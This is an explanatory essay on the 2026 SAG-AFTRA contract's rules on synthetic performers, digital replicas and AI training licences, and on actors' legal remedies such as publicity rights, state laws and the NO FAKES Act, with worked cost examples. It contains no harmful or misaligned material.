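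The Medium's *Hollywood Just Drew a Line in the Sand on AI Actors* (2026), an essay from Andrew Rosen's newsletter on the media business, argues that the clause sets a higher bar than the fee would have. It does in one respect, because a producer could have paid the fee and used a synthetic performer for any reason, whereas the clause requires a reason related to the film. But the fee would have applied to every use, and the clause costs a producer much less if the union does not pursue the case or the arbitrator is lenient.

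The two could have worked together, as they do under the union's reading of the commercials contract. A similar combination in films would have set a minimum cost for every synthetic performer and left the worst cases to the arbitrator.

### Actors who earn more than the minimum

A fee based on scale would have done far less to deter producers from replacing expensive actors. Suppose an established character actor would have cost the producer $100,000 for the same five days, including contributions, and the AI version would cost $10,000 because a larger part needs more work from the software. Using AI would save the producer $90,000. A fee of $7,826 would reduce that saving by less than 9%, to about $82,000.

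Only a fee tied to the pay of the actor who lost the part would remove the incentive, but it would be hard to calculate. If the producer never started negotiating with anyone, the union would have to establish who would have played the role and for how much. Different minimums for different kinds of part would help somewhat. The rate sheet already sets a minimum of $11,290 for a major role in certain hour-long television dramas, calculated as eight days at 10% above the day rate.

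The clause has the same problem in a different form. Its damages are based partly on what a human performer would have been paid, which could mean the $100,000 actor. If so, the gamble is much the same as at scale. With damages of twice the actor's cost, the producer should stop gambling once the chance of losing reaches 45%. The $5,000 in process costs hardly matters beside a saving of $90,000.

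But the producer can reply that it would have cast an unknown at the minimum rate. If the arbitrator accepts that, damages of five times the unknown's cost come to only $39,132. The producer is then better off using the synthetic, even if it is certain to lose the arbitration. Which actor the arbitrator uses for comparison could therefore matter as much as the size of any penalty.

The biggest stars have another kind of protection because people buy tickets to see them. Actors who earn well above scale but do not draw audiences are more exposed, and a scale fee would have done little to protect them.

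### A month's delay

Duncan Crabtree-Ireland expects the process to take about a month. TheWrap reported that a producer would have to allow for this when booking soundstages and locations and scheduling film-makers and performers. It also reported that the union thinks the required negotiations should discourage the use of synthetics, much as the fee does in commercials.

If an idle production costs $50,000 a day, stopping filming for the 26-day bargaining period that Crabtree-Ireland described would cost $1.3 million. No producer would spend that to avoid hiring a $7,826 actor. The delay should therefore work well against last-minute decisions to use AI instead of hiring an actor, such as when someone drops out the week before a scene or the writers have just added a part to a television episode.

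It should have much less effect on a producer who plans ahead. Films take months to prepare, and a producer who gives notice early can bargain while the crew builds sets and other departments hire. The talks then take up only the time of the people in them. A producer can also film the rest of the scene first and add the synthetic performer during editing. This avoids keeping a soundstage waiting, but if the talks fail, the producer may have to bring people back to film an actor in the part.

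The producers most likely to use many synthetic performers are also the best able to accommodate a month's delay, because a plan to replace much of a cast would normally begin long before filming. The delay therefore protects actors better against last-minute decisions than against a deliberate change in how a studio makes films.

### An uncertain result

Crabtree-Ireland also argues that studios will hesitate because they cannot predict an arbitrator's decision. The calculation above only partly supports this, because uncertainty does not by itself raise the average cost of going ahead. If a producer thinks the chance of losing is somewhere between 20% and 60%, and has no reason to think either end of the range more likely, it can plan on 40%.

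Real companies are more cautious than that. An executive who approves a synthetic performer to save $6,826 gets little credit for the saving but will take much of the blame if the case becomes public. Disney dropped the AI sidekick from *Tron: Ares* without an arbitrator forcing it to. So for a single small role, the union is probably right that doubt will be enough to deter companies.

A studio that wants to use synthetics regularly could sensibly spend far more on its first case than the first role would save. If winning that case showed it how to use synthetics in a hundred later roles, each saving $6,826, the win would be worth about $680,000, less the cost of any further disputes. The studio could also choose a case that suits it, such as one over a film in which an invented face has an obvious artistic purpose.

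The union also has an incentive to spend heavily on an early case, because a win with large damages would make its warnings credible to every studio. No studio knows yet whether such an award is likely, and that uncertainty may protect actors mostly until the first few cases are decided.

### How lawyers read the value test

Ivy Kagen Bierman of Loeb & Loeb, one of the few lawyers to assess the clause publicly, told TheWrap that the next contract could make it "more concrete if needed". She views the process favourably, but her comment implies that the current rule is not very concrete, and the next contract is not due until 2030. In her quoted remarks, she does not predict how an arbitrator would read "significant additional value" or whether the phrase will save jobs.

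Jackson Lewis, a law firm that advises employers, is more reserved. Its short summary, *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* (2026), describes the clause as "a bargaining process" for synthetics in human roles and mentions neither the value test nor the damages. Employers who relied on it would learn that they had to talk to the union, but not that they might have to justify the synthetic or pay damages for using it.

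The firm does give employers one piece of advice that supports the union's hopes, which is to consider how their decisions about AI could affect future bargaining. A studio that replaced actors aggressively before 2030 would give the union evidence for a stricter rule and its members a reason to strike for one. That risk does not appear in the calculation for a single film, so a studio deciding film by film might ignore it. But the large studios bargain together through the AMPTP, and a stricter rule or a strike would affect all of them.

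Neither assessment settles how strong the clause is, because the published wording allows two readings. An arbitrator could require a specific artistic benefit that neither a human nor a replica could provide, which would stop most synthetic performers, or could accept a director's sincere preference for an invented face, which would stop very few.

### Hiring only a voice

A generated figure with a hired actor's voice falls outside the definition of a synthetic, so a producer who uses one may not need to win the argument about value.

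In the five-day example, one day of recording costs $1,565 with contributions, and the software costs another $1,000. The total is $2,565, compared with $7,826 for an actor on set. The producer saves $5,261, about 77% of what a full synthetic would save, and does not have to notify the union under the synthetics clause.

The exemption dates from 2023. That year's definition, reproduced by AMT Lab, an arts-management research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, also excluded any role for which the producer had hired a performer. Hiring an actor to voice a character might therefore exclude the character on both grounds. The 2026 deal kept both exclusions.

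There are reasons to draw the line there, since animation has always paired human voices with invented bodies, and an actor who voices a character gives a real performance and earns union pay. But in a live-action film, the arrangement reduces five days of work to one. It could also remove the need for a stunt double or a lighting stand-in.

The union could still argue that a film full of generated bodies voiced by hired actors breaks the studios' promises to favour human performances and to keep human performers in covered work. As the Association of Talent Agents summarises them, those promises are not limited to synthetics. The studios would reply that the promises belong to a set of protections against synthetics, and that the damages are for performances "for which the Synthetic was used". The studios would probably have the stronger case on the summary's wording, but the binding text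 may differ.

### One actor's replica in many films

A synthetic performer has to add something that even a digital replica could not, so replicas are the natural alternative for a producer who wants to use AI.

In this comparison of value, the contract allows "digital replication" to count as human performance. That could worry actors, because a studio might fill a film with replicas and claim to have kept its promise to favour humans. The union would have a good answer, since the summary limits the phrase to "this purpose", meaning the comparison. But the ordinary replica rules do not address a related problem.

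Those rules protect the person whose face and voice the producer copies, but not the actor who would have played the part if the replica had not been available. Unlike a working actor, who can be in only one place at a time, a replica can appear in ten films in the same week. If one actor agrees to this, that actor collects ten fees and up to nine others lose a job with no say in the decision. The agents' summary lists no limit on how many roles one performer's replica may play.

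How often this happens will depend largely on how "use" is defined when a producer owes the minimum for an independently created replica. If a use means the whole role, the producer in the five-day example pays $1,565 including contributions, plus $1,000 for the software, and again saves $5,261. If the producer owes a day's pay for each day the actor would have worked, the replica costs $8,826 and saves nothing on pay.

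Under the daily reading, using a replica would be almost exactly like using a synthetic performer subject to the fee. But the payment would go to the actor who had been copied, so it would deter the producer without compensating the actor who lost the part. An actor with a recognisable face could demand more than the minimum, which would discourage the use of replicas further. The greatest risk is that actors with little bargaining power will accept low pay to appear as replicas in many small parts, undercutting others in the same position.

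### Extras and phone dramas

The synthetics clause may also protect extras less than it protects actors with lines. A producer pays an extra at least $231 a day, or about $281 with the 21.5% contribution that SAGindie gives for background performers. Two hundred days of extras' work cost about $56,000 at that rate. A generated crowd needs no individual voices or close-ups, so it is easier to produce than a speaking part, and the producer can save a large sum by buying a single effect.

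The clause may not cover such a crowd. In the agents' summary, most of the replica protections refer to a "performer or background actor", but the synthetics clause refers to a "natural performer" and a "human role". A studio could argue that the negotiators would have mentioned background actors if they had meant to include them. The union could answer that a person in a crowd is playing a human role and that the contract covers many extras' work. The older rules on the minimum number of extras and on extras' replicas would still apply, but they were not written for crowds of invented people.

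Vertical dramas, serials with very short episodes made for a phone held upright, are another weak spot. They tend to have small budgets, and a small screen hides some of the faults in generated faces. The Association of Talent Agents says that vertical dramas made by AMPTP companies now fall under a side agreement for new media, which makes pay negotiable and omits some of the contract's usual terms. The association does not specify whether the protections against synthetics are among the omitted terms.

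If an AMPTP company starts making vertical dramas on more than an experimental basis, the union can ask for a meeting about terms. If the two sides cannot agree, the union may publish recommendations for people negotiating their own contracts. Those recommendations do not guarantee actors a minimum, and a company outside the AMPTP does not have to meet with the union.

Low pay gives actors some protection from being replaced. On an ultra-low-budget film, the union's minimum is $257 a day, so a five-day part costs $1,568 with contributions. Replacing the actor with a $1,000 synthetic performer saves only $568. The smallest productions have more to gain from generating crowds and settings they couldn't otherwise afford than from replacing the few actors they hire.

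### What has happened to acting jobs

Actors have lost a lot of work since 2022, but most of the known decline began before synthetics could have caused it. Shooting days in Los Angeles County had almost halved by 2025, after the strikes and the studios' push to make streaming profitable. In May 2026, studio sources were still calling synthetics hypothetical. If that was true, synthetics in major studio films cannot explain the decline.

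Other uses of AI, such as correcting dialogue with software instead of reshooting a scene, may have contributed a little. Shooting days do not measure that loss well. They also do not distinguish a production that was never made from one that moved to Georgia or Britain, where it may have employed just as many actors.

Reports of hardship among members have the same limitation. The World Socialist Web Site's *SAG-AFTRA bureaucracy purges the rank-and-file* (November 2026) attacked the union for removing hundreds of members over unpaid dues during what it called mass layoffs in a shrinking industry. Lost work could plausibly explain the unpaid dues, but hundreds of people are less than 1% of the union's roughly 160,000 members, and members fell behind on dues long before AI could generate convincing faces.

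Crabtree-Ireland acknowledged to TheWrap that many members fear a severe loss of jobs for working-class actors if studios adopt replicas and synthetics on a large scale. The fear is a reasonable forecast, since studios can save money on even a small part, but it is not evidence that the loss has begun, and the article gives no count of jobs already lost.

A better test would compare the amount of acting work with the amount of production. Suppose shooting days fell by 10% in a year and actors' paid days fell by 15%. Paid days per shooting day would have fallen by just under 6%. AI could explain at most that 6% through smaller casts and fewer days on set, and producers might also have cut casts simply to save money. Comparing productions that used generative AI heavily with similar ones that did not would further narrow the estimate of AI's effect.

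The pension and health plans could help with such a study, because producers contribute a percentage of covered pay. The plans' records could show whether pay was falling faster for extras and day performers than for leading actors. If synthetics were responsible, the losses should appear first in small parts, whereas a general fall in production would affect parts of every size.

Some of the damage could come from films that still employ actors. In India, a studio used AI to re-cut the 2013 film *Raanjhanaa* over the public objection of its lead actor. The Medium reports that the new version sold 35% of available Tamil-language tickets in its month of release. Nobody in the original cast lost a role, and the figure does not show how many people would have watched the film without the changes. But the episode suggests that a studio can alter a performance without bringing the actor back and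 still find an audience.

The 2026 contracts do little for people who lose their jobs despite the new rules. According to Jackson Lewis, the directors' agreement set up an employer-funded training programme to help directors adapt to AI. The agents' excerpt from the actors' deal lists no similar programme. Retraining would be a poor substitute for acting work, but it might help an actor who moved into performance capture or replica licensing.

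### No public case so far

The clause took effect on 1 July 2026. News searches late in the year found no report of a producer notifying the union about a synthetic, bargaining over one or going to arbitration, but the searches were too limited to rule out a case. Bargaining and arbitration are also usually private. The union would have good reason to announce a large award, but less reason to publicise a negotiation that ended quietly or a case it lost.

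The Medium argues that the real test will be whether anyone enforces the arbitration clause. A case would show how an arbitrator reads the value test and what the damages might be. But the absence of cases is hard to interpret. It could mean that the clause deters studios from replacing actors, that synthetics are not yet good enough to replace them, or that studios have found figures that fall outside the definition.

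Outsiders could learn more from the number of notices. If studios gave many notices and then hired actors after talking to the union, the process would be working much as Crabtree-Ireland predicts. If they gave none while generated faces became common on screen, the definition would probably be the problem. The union could publish the number without naming the productions.

Netflix's next contract may indicate where the rules are going. The company is bound by the main contract but has also had its own agreement with SAG-AFTRA since 2019. *SAG-AFTRA Reaches Tentative Deal With Netflix on Stand-Alone Contract* (Fuster, 2026) reported on 17 November that the two had reached a new agreement, with details to be released after the union's national board votes. The 2022 version extended coverage to voice actors in dubs and guaranteed residuals for stunt performers, and both groups have reason to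 worry about AI. Netflix has also been more open than its rivals about using generative AI, so a stricter definition of a synthetic performer, or a clear rule on generated crowds, would matter more there than at a studio that is still experimenting.

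## Who is asked and paid when performances train AI models?

Actors' work can help produce a synthetic performer that doesn't look or sound like any of them. A company trains a video model on a huge number of recorded clips, usually with captions. In a common method, software adds random noise to each clip and adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model can remove the noise. After training on enough clips, the model can generate a new scene from pure noise and a written request.

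A model might be trained on thousands of scenes in which an actor hears bad news, and learn from them how long a face tends to stay still and when the eyes drop. If a producer then asks it to generate a widow in a hospital corridor, nobody can recognise those actors in her. The replica rules therefore do not protect them, and any payment the union negotiates for a synthetic performer need not go to them. Any claim they have must rest on the use of their performances in training.

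A convincing replica of an actor does not prove that a company trained its model on that actor's films. According to Notebookcheck, Seedance 2.0 users can supply images, audio and video for the software to work from, so the Cruise–Pitt clip is weak evidence about what ByteDance used for training.

### What ByteDance has disclosed

ByteDance has disclosed very little about Seedance's training data. Its technical report on an earlier version, *Seedance 1.0* (2025), refers to "multi-source data curation" and careful captioning of the videos. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the training data and methods for Seedance 2.0 as undisclosed.

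The other claims about ByteDance's training data are allegations. Disney accused ByteDance of loading Seedance with a "pirated library" of Disney characters, and Netflix demanded that the company remove its works from the training datasets, according to Segmind's *Seedance 2.0 Copyright Issues*. In October, MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026) reported that ByteDance must also face a lawsuit alleging that it scraped YouTube videos to train models such as MagicVideo. That suit concerns a different model, and a court can let a case proceed without finding the allegations true.

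Disney's accusation is plausible, because a model that can generate a famous character from a text prompt alone was almost certainly trained on images of that character. That ability does not show which films ByteDance used, though, and an actor with a small role in one of them has no practical way to find out that it was.

ByteDance's safeguards mostly restrict how people use Seedance, rather than what it is trained on. In CapCut, ByteDance's video-editing app, Seedance blocks uploaded images that contain real faces or copyrighted characters. This makes replicas harder to produce but does not remove what the model has already learned. Netflix's demand went further, but deleting a film from a dataset does not change a model already trained on it. ByteDance would have to retrain the model or find another way to remove the film's influence.

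### Who owns a performance

An actor in a studio film usually owns no part of its copyright. SAG-AFTRA's *FAQs on AI*, written for members after the 2023 deal, says that the employer "legally owns all materials created from your work on a motion picture". It describes the actor's rights over replicas as exceptions that the union won through bargaining. Residuals and the right to approve and be paid for the reuse of clips also came from bargaining.

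A producer who puts ten seconds of an actor's old film into a new one generally needs the actor's consent and has to pay the actor. The union has not won an equivalent right for AI training. If a studio licenses the whole film to an AI company for training, the fee goes to the studio. Residuals do not clearly cover such licences, because they are payments for showing a film to viewers, and a training licence does not involve showing it to anyone.

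A court victory over AI companies would not necessarily help actors. If courts required companies to get permission before training on a copyrighted film, the companies would have to ask the copyright owner, which is normally the studio. The right of publicity also does little for actors when the model produces a face that nobody recognises.

This weakens one of the union's explanations for why its 2023 contract didn't stop studios from training AI on members' work, as many members had wanted. The union told them that the courts and the US Copyright Office were still considering the subject, and that it could return to the issue if they found that training required consent. Such a finding would strengthen the studios' position against AI companies, but actors would still need a contract that gave them a say in the training or a share of the money.

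### From a letter to a consent rule

In a letter, SAG-AFTRA's general counsel called training AI models on members' work a mandatory subject of bargaining. If that is right, an employer such as a studio must negotiate in good faith before it starts the training, though it does not have to accept the union's terms.

The union can argue that a model trained on actors' performances may later replace them, and a studio can reply that licensing a ten-year-old film changes nobody's current pay, hours or working conditions. Jackson Lewis advised employers in 2025 to analyse generative AI case by case, which suggests it did not think they could safely rely on either argument for every use.

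The 2023 TV/Theatrical contract did not settle the dispute over AI training. The writers' union reserved the right to argue that its contract or other law prohibited training on its members' work. SAG-AFTRA told members that it had kept the same right, even though its contract would not mention it. The directors' agreement did not address the issue.

The first real limit came in the 2025 commercials contract. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland said at the SeriesFest television festival in Denver that the union had not achieved one "in any prior contract until just now" (No Film School, *SAG Lays Out What AI Protections It Will Seek In The Future*). He said the union had wanted the same protection in the 2023 film and television contract but failed to get it despite the strike. The advertisers agreed to their contract without a strike (Johnston, Rothaus and colleagues, 2025, *New SAG-AFTRA Commercials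 Contract Is Now in Effect*).

The SAG-AFTRA memorandum for commercials bars advertisers from using performers' recorded work to train generative AI, or letting anyone else do so, "without consent of the Union". When SAG-AFTRA announced the deal, it said only that companies could not train AI on performers' data "without consent", which members could easily have taken to mean their own consent.

Because the union holds the right to consent to AI training, an advertiser cannot pressure a newcomer into signing it away. But an actor who objects to all AI training cannot veto it if the union agrees. The clause also does not guarantee payment, so the union would have to demand it as a condition of its consent.

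The rule also covers old recordings. An advertiser needs the union's consent to train a model on a commercial from 2005, just as it would for a new one, but the rule does not apply to training that took place before the 2025 contract.

The AI terms leave a gap when an advertiser sells its commercials. After a proper transfer, the seller is no longer responsible under those terms for what happens to the commercials. The standard transfer form requires the buyer to follow the contract's other relevant provisions, so a buyer that signs it probably takes on the training rule. The union would then have to enforce that rule against a company it might never have dealt with.

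### The 2026 duty to notify

The 2026 TV/Theatrical contract contains a training clause too, but it is much weaker. According to the Association of Talent Agents, a producer has to notify the union in writing if it grants a licence to train AI on performances made under the union's main film and television agreements. The duty applies only if all of these conditions are met:

- the licence provides for compensation to the producer;
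- the company receiving it is a third party not affiliated with the producer;
- the AI system is public-facing and commercially available.

If the union asks, the producer must meet with it to discuss the licence, including "remuneration, if any". The table compares the two contracts in six cases.

| What happens to the footage | 2025 commercials contract | 2026 TV/Theatrical contract |
|---|---|---|
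| The producer trains its own model | The union must consent | No notice |
| The producer licenses a sister company to train on it | The union must consent | No notice |
| An outside company gets a free training licence | The union must consent | No notice |
| An outside company pays for a licence to train a private model for one studio | The union must consent | No notice |
| An outside company pays for a licence to train a video generator that it sells to the public | The union must consent | Written notice, and a meeting on request |
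| An outside company scrapes the footage without a licence | The contract does not bind that company | The contract does not bind that company |

The first case may matter most for jobs. If Netflix trained a model on union performances in its own films and used it to generate background characters, it would not have to notify the union about the training. It might later have to notify the union about the characters if they counted as synthetics in human roles. The actors whose performances it used would have no say at either stage.

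The requirement that the producer receive compensation could cause disputes. Suppose a studio lets an AI company train on 500 films in exchange for free use of the resulting software. The studio might argue that it was not paid. The union could reasonably reply that the software is worth money, since the studio would otherwise have to buy it. The summary does not define compensation, so it is unclear whether the term covers such an exchange.

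A studio's subsidiary would presumably be an affiliate, but it is also unclear from the summary whether an AI company would become one if the studio bought 5% of its shares. If so, a studio could avoid giving notice by investing in the AI company it licenses its films to.

The AI system must also be both public-facing and commercially available. A free research model that anyone can download may not be commercially available, and a product sold only to film studios may not be public-facing. Either could still be trained on actors' performances. The studio product would arguably threaten actors more than a public app, because its customers are the companies that hire them.

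Even when every condition is met, the union cannot block the licence. The summary gives no deadline for the notice, and its wording ("grants a license") suggests the studio may already have signed. Any meeting is subject to "appropriate confidentiality agreements", so the union might learn the price but not be free to tell the actors in the films. The promise of damages beyond an actor's lost wage is in the clause on synthetics and does not seem to cover training. A studio that ignored its duty to notify would probably still face a complaint under the contract, but the union might struggle to show what harm the missing notice had caused.

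The studios agreed to similar terms with the other unions in 2026. The writers' contract also requires written notice when a company licenses scripts to train a public-facing, commercially available system, and the directors won new transparency rules on training licences, according to Jackson Lewis. The similar terms suggest that the studios had settled on a common limit, and were willing to tell the unions about some licensing deals but not to let them veto any.

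The clause could complicate the general counsel's argument. A studio might claim that the two sides have now bargained over training and agreed on notice, so it owes nothing more until 2030. The union could reply that a clause about one kind of licence does not settle the terms for other kinds. That reply would be strongest for in-house training, which the clause does not mention.

The notices should still be useful, because AI companies' payments to studios are normally private, and a union can hardly ask for a reasonable share of a price it does not know. By 2030 SAG-AFTRA may have seen enough licences to propose a percentage based on real figures.

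### Deals that are public

In December 2025, Disney and OpenAI announced the best-known deal between a studio and an AI company. It let users generate Disney's characters but excluded actors' faces and voices. Those terms cover output, and permission to generate a character is separate from permission to train on the films in which it appears.

SAG-AFTRA responded cautiously in a statement reposted by Fanboy Factor, saying that both companies had contacted it and assured it that they would meet their "contractual and legal obligations to performers". That promise was limited because studios' contracts with actors did not then require consent or payment for training. The union also said it had spent months in frank discussions with OpenAI about protecting performers, and it supported Disney's demand that Google stop infringing copyrights. Two months later, it similarly supported the studios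 against ByteDance.

OpenAI retreated from video in 2026, according to the headline of *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, so its deal with Disney probably did not survive in its original form. If the deal had begun under the 2026 contract and included training, the union might have had to argue about whether Disney's planned investment made the two companies affiliates.

A deal between Lionsgate and the AI company Runway is more directly about training. In September 2024, they announced that Runway would train a custom model on the studio's film and television library. A model built for one studio's use would seem to fall outside the 2026 duty because it would not be public-facing, regardless of how much the studio received for the films.

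ByteDance has at least partly settled its dispute with the studios' trade group, the Motion Picture Association. In August 2026 the two signed a copyright agreement covering Seedance and ByteDance's image generator, Seedream, according to Business Standard's *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026). The agreement concerns copyrights that the studios own, so it would not by itself give actors a share of anything. If a studio later sold ByteDance a licence to train Seedance on its films, that would be a clear case for notice under the 2026 contract.

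### Whether owning the film is enough

The studios' case begins with ownership. A studio pays for a film, takes the risk that it will fail and receives the copyright in return. It has already paid the actors, and it owes them residuals when it sells the film in new markets. If it may license the film to a broadcaster without asking each actor, it can argue that it should be free to license it to an AI company too. The model may learn from thousands of films without reproducing any single performance.

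A veto could also be impractical, because a film contains the work of writers, directors, composers and many others as well as actors. If every group could block a training licence, AI companies might find it easier to scrape the films and fight the studios in court, and then nobody would be paid.

Crabtree-Ireland answers that consent and compensation should come first. Actors agreed to appear in a film, and most in older films could not have imagined that their performances would help build a substitute for them. A rerun may also bring an actor new fans, whereas a trained model may compete with the actor for parts.

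The commercials contract strengthens the union's reply by showing that ownership does not rule out a consent requirement. Advertisers also own their recordings, and they still agreed to ask the union first. But they probably gave up less than studios would, because few advertisers would expect to earn much by licensing old commercials, while a studio's library is one of its most valuable assets.

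Paying actors would be easier than giving them a veto, but the amounts might disappoint them. Suppose an AI company paid $50 million to train on 1,000 films and the actors' share was 10%. If each film had 40 speaking parts, the actors' $5 million would come to $125 a part, about a tenth of the minimum pay for one day's work. The studio could sell the same licence to other companies, and ten deals would bring the total to $1,250 a part. Dividing the money by salary or screen time would give the stars more and other actors less.

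Payment for training could work like residuals. Under residuals, a studio can sell a film without asking the cast each time, and the actors get a share under a formula the union has already negotiated. A similar formula for training would address the studios' practical objection and still pay the actors. But only a right to refuse would protect an actor who does not want to help train a replacement at any price.

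## What actors can do about a company outside the contract

Neither ByteDance nor Ruairi Robinson, who made the Cruise–Pitt clip, has ever signed a contract with SAG-AFTRA. A signatory would have needed both actors' consent to put the clip's fight in a film. The union can't file a grievance against ByteDance or Robinson or take them to arbitration, so actors have to rely on existing law, a new law from Congress, or public and commercial pressure.

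### Suing over the clip

Neither Tom Cruise nor Brad Pitt is known to have sued. Their most obvious claim would be under California's right of publicity, which has two versions. A statute covers the knowing use of a person's name, voice or likeness on products or in advertising, with minimum damages of $750. The older version, which judges developed, also covers uses that benefit the defendant in other ways.

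Robinson was not paid to post the clip, so the statute is a poor fit. The older right fits better because a film-maker gains from worldwide attention, but Robinson would plead free speech. To judge that defense, California courts look at whether the defendant turned a celebrity's likeness into something new or merely reproduced it. In 2011 an appeals court let the band No Doubt pursue a claim over a video game in which lifelike copies of its members performed rock songs, as the real band does. Robinson's clip similarly shows a copy of Cruise doing what Cruise is famous for.

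Robinson could point to the absurd dialogue about Jeffrey Epstein and to a 2018 decision against Olivia de Havilland, in which a California appeals court held that the producers of a television drama did not need her permission to portray her. But an actress played de Havilland, whereas Robinson used the stars' own faces. A judge could decide either way, and the actors might win less than the case cost them. A defamation claim would be weaker, because few viewers would have taken the line about Cruise killing Epstein as fact.

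ByteDance has far more money than its customer, but the actors would have to show that the company itself had used their faces. Aron Peterson's doubts about the "2 line prompt" are relevant because the argument against ByteDance depends on what Robinson gave the software. If he typed two names and the software supplied the faces, the actors could argue that ByteDance was selling a product with their likenesses built in. If he uploaded photographs and footage of stuntmen, ByteDance looks more like the maker of an editing program. The company's records might show which he did.

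The actors could also sue X, where Robinson posted the clip. Section 230, a federal law, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, with an exception for intellectual property. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether that exception includes state publicity rights. The court that covers California held in 2007 that it does not, while the one that covers Pennsylvania held in 2021 that it does, so on this point the actors would do better suing in Pennsylvania.

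Under federal trademark law, actors can sue for false endorsement when the use of their identity is likely to make people think they approved a product. Tom Waits made this claim against Frito-Lay, which had hired a singer to imitate his voice in a Doritos commercial. Robinson's clip advertised nothing, and he told viewers that he had made it with AI. The claim would be much stronger if ByteDance had used the clip to sell Seedance.

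Copyright helps studios more than actors. A film-maker dubbed a five-second performance by the actress Cindy Lee Garcia and put it into an anti-Islamic video without her knowledge, and she received death threats. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled against her because she probably had no copyright in her performance. Cruise and Pitt would face the same obstacle. A studio would also have trouble with the Seedance clip, because it shows a new scene.

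### Reaching a company in Beijing

An American court can hear a case against a foreign company only if the company has a sufficient connection with the place, usually because it does business there. When the clip appeared, Seedance 2.0 was available only in China, according to Fortune (2026), so ByteDance could argue that it had not offered the product to Americans. That argument is harder to make now that ByteDance's models are available through TikTok's American joint venture.

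If a foreign company has too few contacts with any single state to be sued there, a court hearing a federal claim can sometimes count its contacts with the whole country instead. The right of publicity is state law, so courts can't do this for publicity claims. A federal likeness right would therefore make ByteDance easier to sue, regardless of what the right covered.

The actors would then have to deliver the lawsuit through official channels in China, which can take many months. If they won, no treaty would require Chinese courts to enforce the judgment. They might instead collect in the United States, where ByteDance owns a minority stake in the TikTok joint venture. Courts can reach the company, as one showed in October when it let a scraping lawsuit against ByteDance proceed.

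Actors can also sue in China. Its civil code forbids using technology to forge a person's likeness without consent, and the person does not have to prove that anyone profited. In 2024 the Beijing Internet Court awarded a voice artist 250,000 yuan, about $35,000, after companies turned recordings of her into an AI voice. In 2026 Zhao Liying, a Chinese film and television star, brought a case in China against a platform linked to ByteDance.

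Zhao does not have the problems of distance that an American would. If Cruise or Pitt hired Chinese lawyers and sued in Beijing, the court might also apply American law, because Chinese courts generally apply the law of the place where the victim lives when someone infringes personal rights online.

### State laws written with AI in mind

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects voices and faces, and lets people sue over unauthorised copies even outside advertising. It also covers software whose primary purpose is to copy people without permission. A program made to imitate one singer might qualify, but Seedance can also generate cities and invented people, so ByteDance would have a good defence.

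California passed two laws in 2024 with SAG-AFTRA's support. Under one, a contract term that lets a replica do work the performer would have done in person is unenforceable if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the use and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union. This law is most useful to non-union actors, whom the TV/Theatrical contract does not protect. The other requires consent from a dead performer's estate for replicas in films and recordings, and sets minimum damages of $10,000. Neither would have helped Cruise or Pitt, who are alive and had no contract with Robinson.

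A New York law covers synthetic performers, which the other laws do not. Since June 2026, it has required advertisers to disclose any synthetic performer they knowingly use in a commercial. The penalty is $1,000 for the first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The law does not cover films, and advertisers can still use a synthetic performer in place of an actor if they disclose it.

### The federal right in the NO FAKES Act

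SAG-AFTRA wants a single national law and has put most of its effort into the NO FAKES Act. Sean Astin called the bill "a powerful and necessary step" when senators introduced the current version on 20 May 2026 (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, 2026). By mid-June, an open letter from union members supporting it had 16,000 signatures (Fuster, *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures*, 2026).

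The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), in the version that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved, would give everyone, famous or not, the right to authorise digital replicas of their voice or likeness. The bill defines a replica as new, computer-generated, highly realistic and readily identifiable as a particular person. The definition covers replicas that show the person in a work they never appeared in, or that materially alter the fundamental character of a performance they did give.

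People could license the right but could not sell it during their lifetime. A licence could last no more than ten years and would need a signature and a reasonably specific description of the use. Those limits would not apply where a union contract already deals with replicas, so SAG-AFTRA's terms would still govern its members' work for signatories. After a person's death, the right would pass to their heirs for ten years, and the heirs could renew it for up to 70 years if they kept using it.

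If the law had been in force in February, the Cruise and Pitt figures would easily have met the definition. Robinson would have been liable for publishing them if he knew the two men had not agreed, unless the clip qualified as satire or parody. Labelling the clip "made with AI" would not have been a defence.

The minimum damages depend on the defendant, and an actor could claim actual losses and the defendant's profits instead if they came to more:

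| Who makes the replica public | Minimum damages |
|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 for each work |
| An online service that made a good-faith effort to follow the rules | $25,000 for each work |
| An online service that did not | $5,000 for each copy, showing or transmission, up to $750,000 for each work |
| Any other company | $25,000 for each work |

ByteDance would probably have owed nothing for supplying the software. The bill protects companies that distribute a tool unless the tool is primarily designed to copy specific people without permission, has little other commercial use, or is marketed for that purpose. Seedance is a general video generator, so the actors would have to show that ByteDance had promoted it as a way to copy particular stars.

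The bill that SAG-AFTRA has presented as its main answer to this kind of video has a large gap. It would let actors sue the user but not the company that made the model, even though the union blamed the new model in February for enabling infringement. An AI company gives up little by supporting a law aimed mostly at other people, which helps explain why the bill's unusual list of supporters includes OpenAI and TikTok as well as the union, Disney and the Motion Picture Association.

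Still, there is a case for the protection. A general-purpose tool has millions of users, and a company liable for every replica they published might have to block all realistic depictions of people, including people who had consented. The bill could have imposed a narrower duty on toolmakers to take reasonable precautions, such as refusing prompts that name living actors, but it does not.

### Taking a clip down

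The bill's takedown procedure would be more useful to most actors because it does not require a lawsuit. An actor would send the website a notice identifying the clip and stating in good faith that it was unauthorised and that no exception applied. The website would have to remove the clip as soon as was technically and practically feasible, or it could lose its legal protection.

A site made up mainly of users' uploads, such as X or TikTok, would also have to remove later uploads that matched the clip's digital fingerprint, a code that identifies a particular file or recording. Actors would then not have to send a new notice for every exact copy. The site would choose the matching method, so a cropped or recut clip might go undetected. It would have no other duty to search for replicas.

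The bill would also treat the federal right as intellectual property, which would settle the appeals courts' disagreement over Section 230 for claims under the new law. Actors could ask a court clerk for a subpoena to identify an anonymous uploader. They would not have needed one for Robinson, who posted under his own name, but many people who make deepfakes post anonymously.

The bill would not let unions such as SAG-AFTRA sue, although it would let record companies sue on behalf of singers under exclusive contract. The person copied could also sue, as could a parent if that person was a child, and anyone who held a licence to authorise replicas. Anyone an actor authorises could send a takedown notice, so the union could offer to do this for members who have no agent or lawyer.

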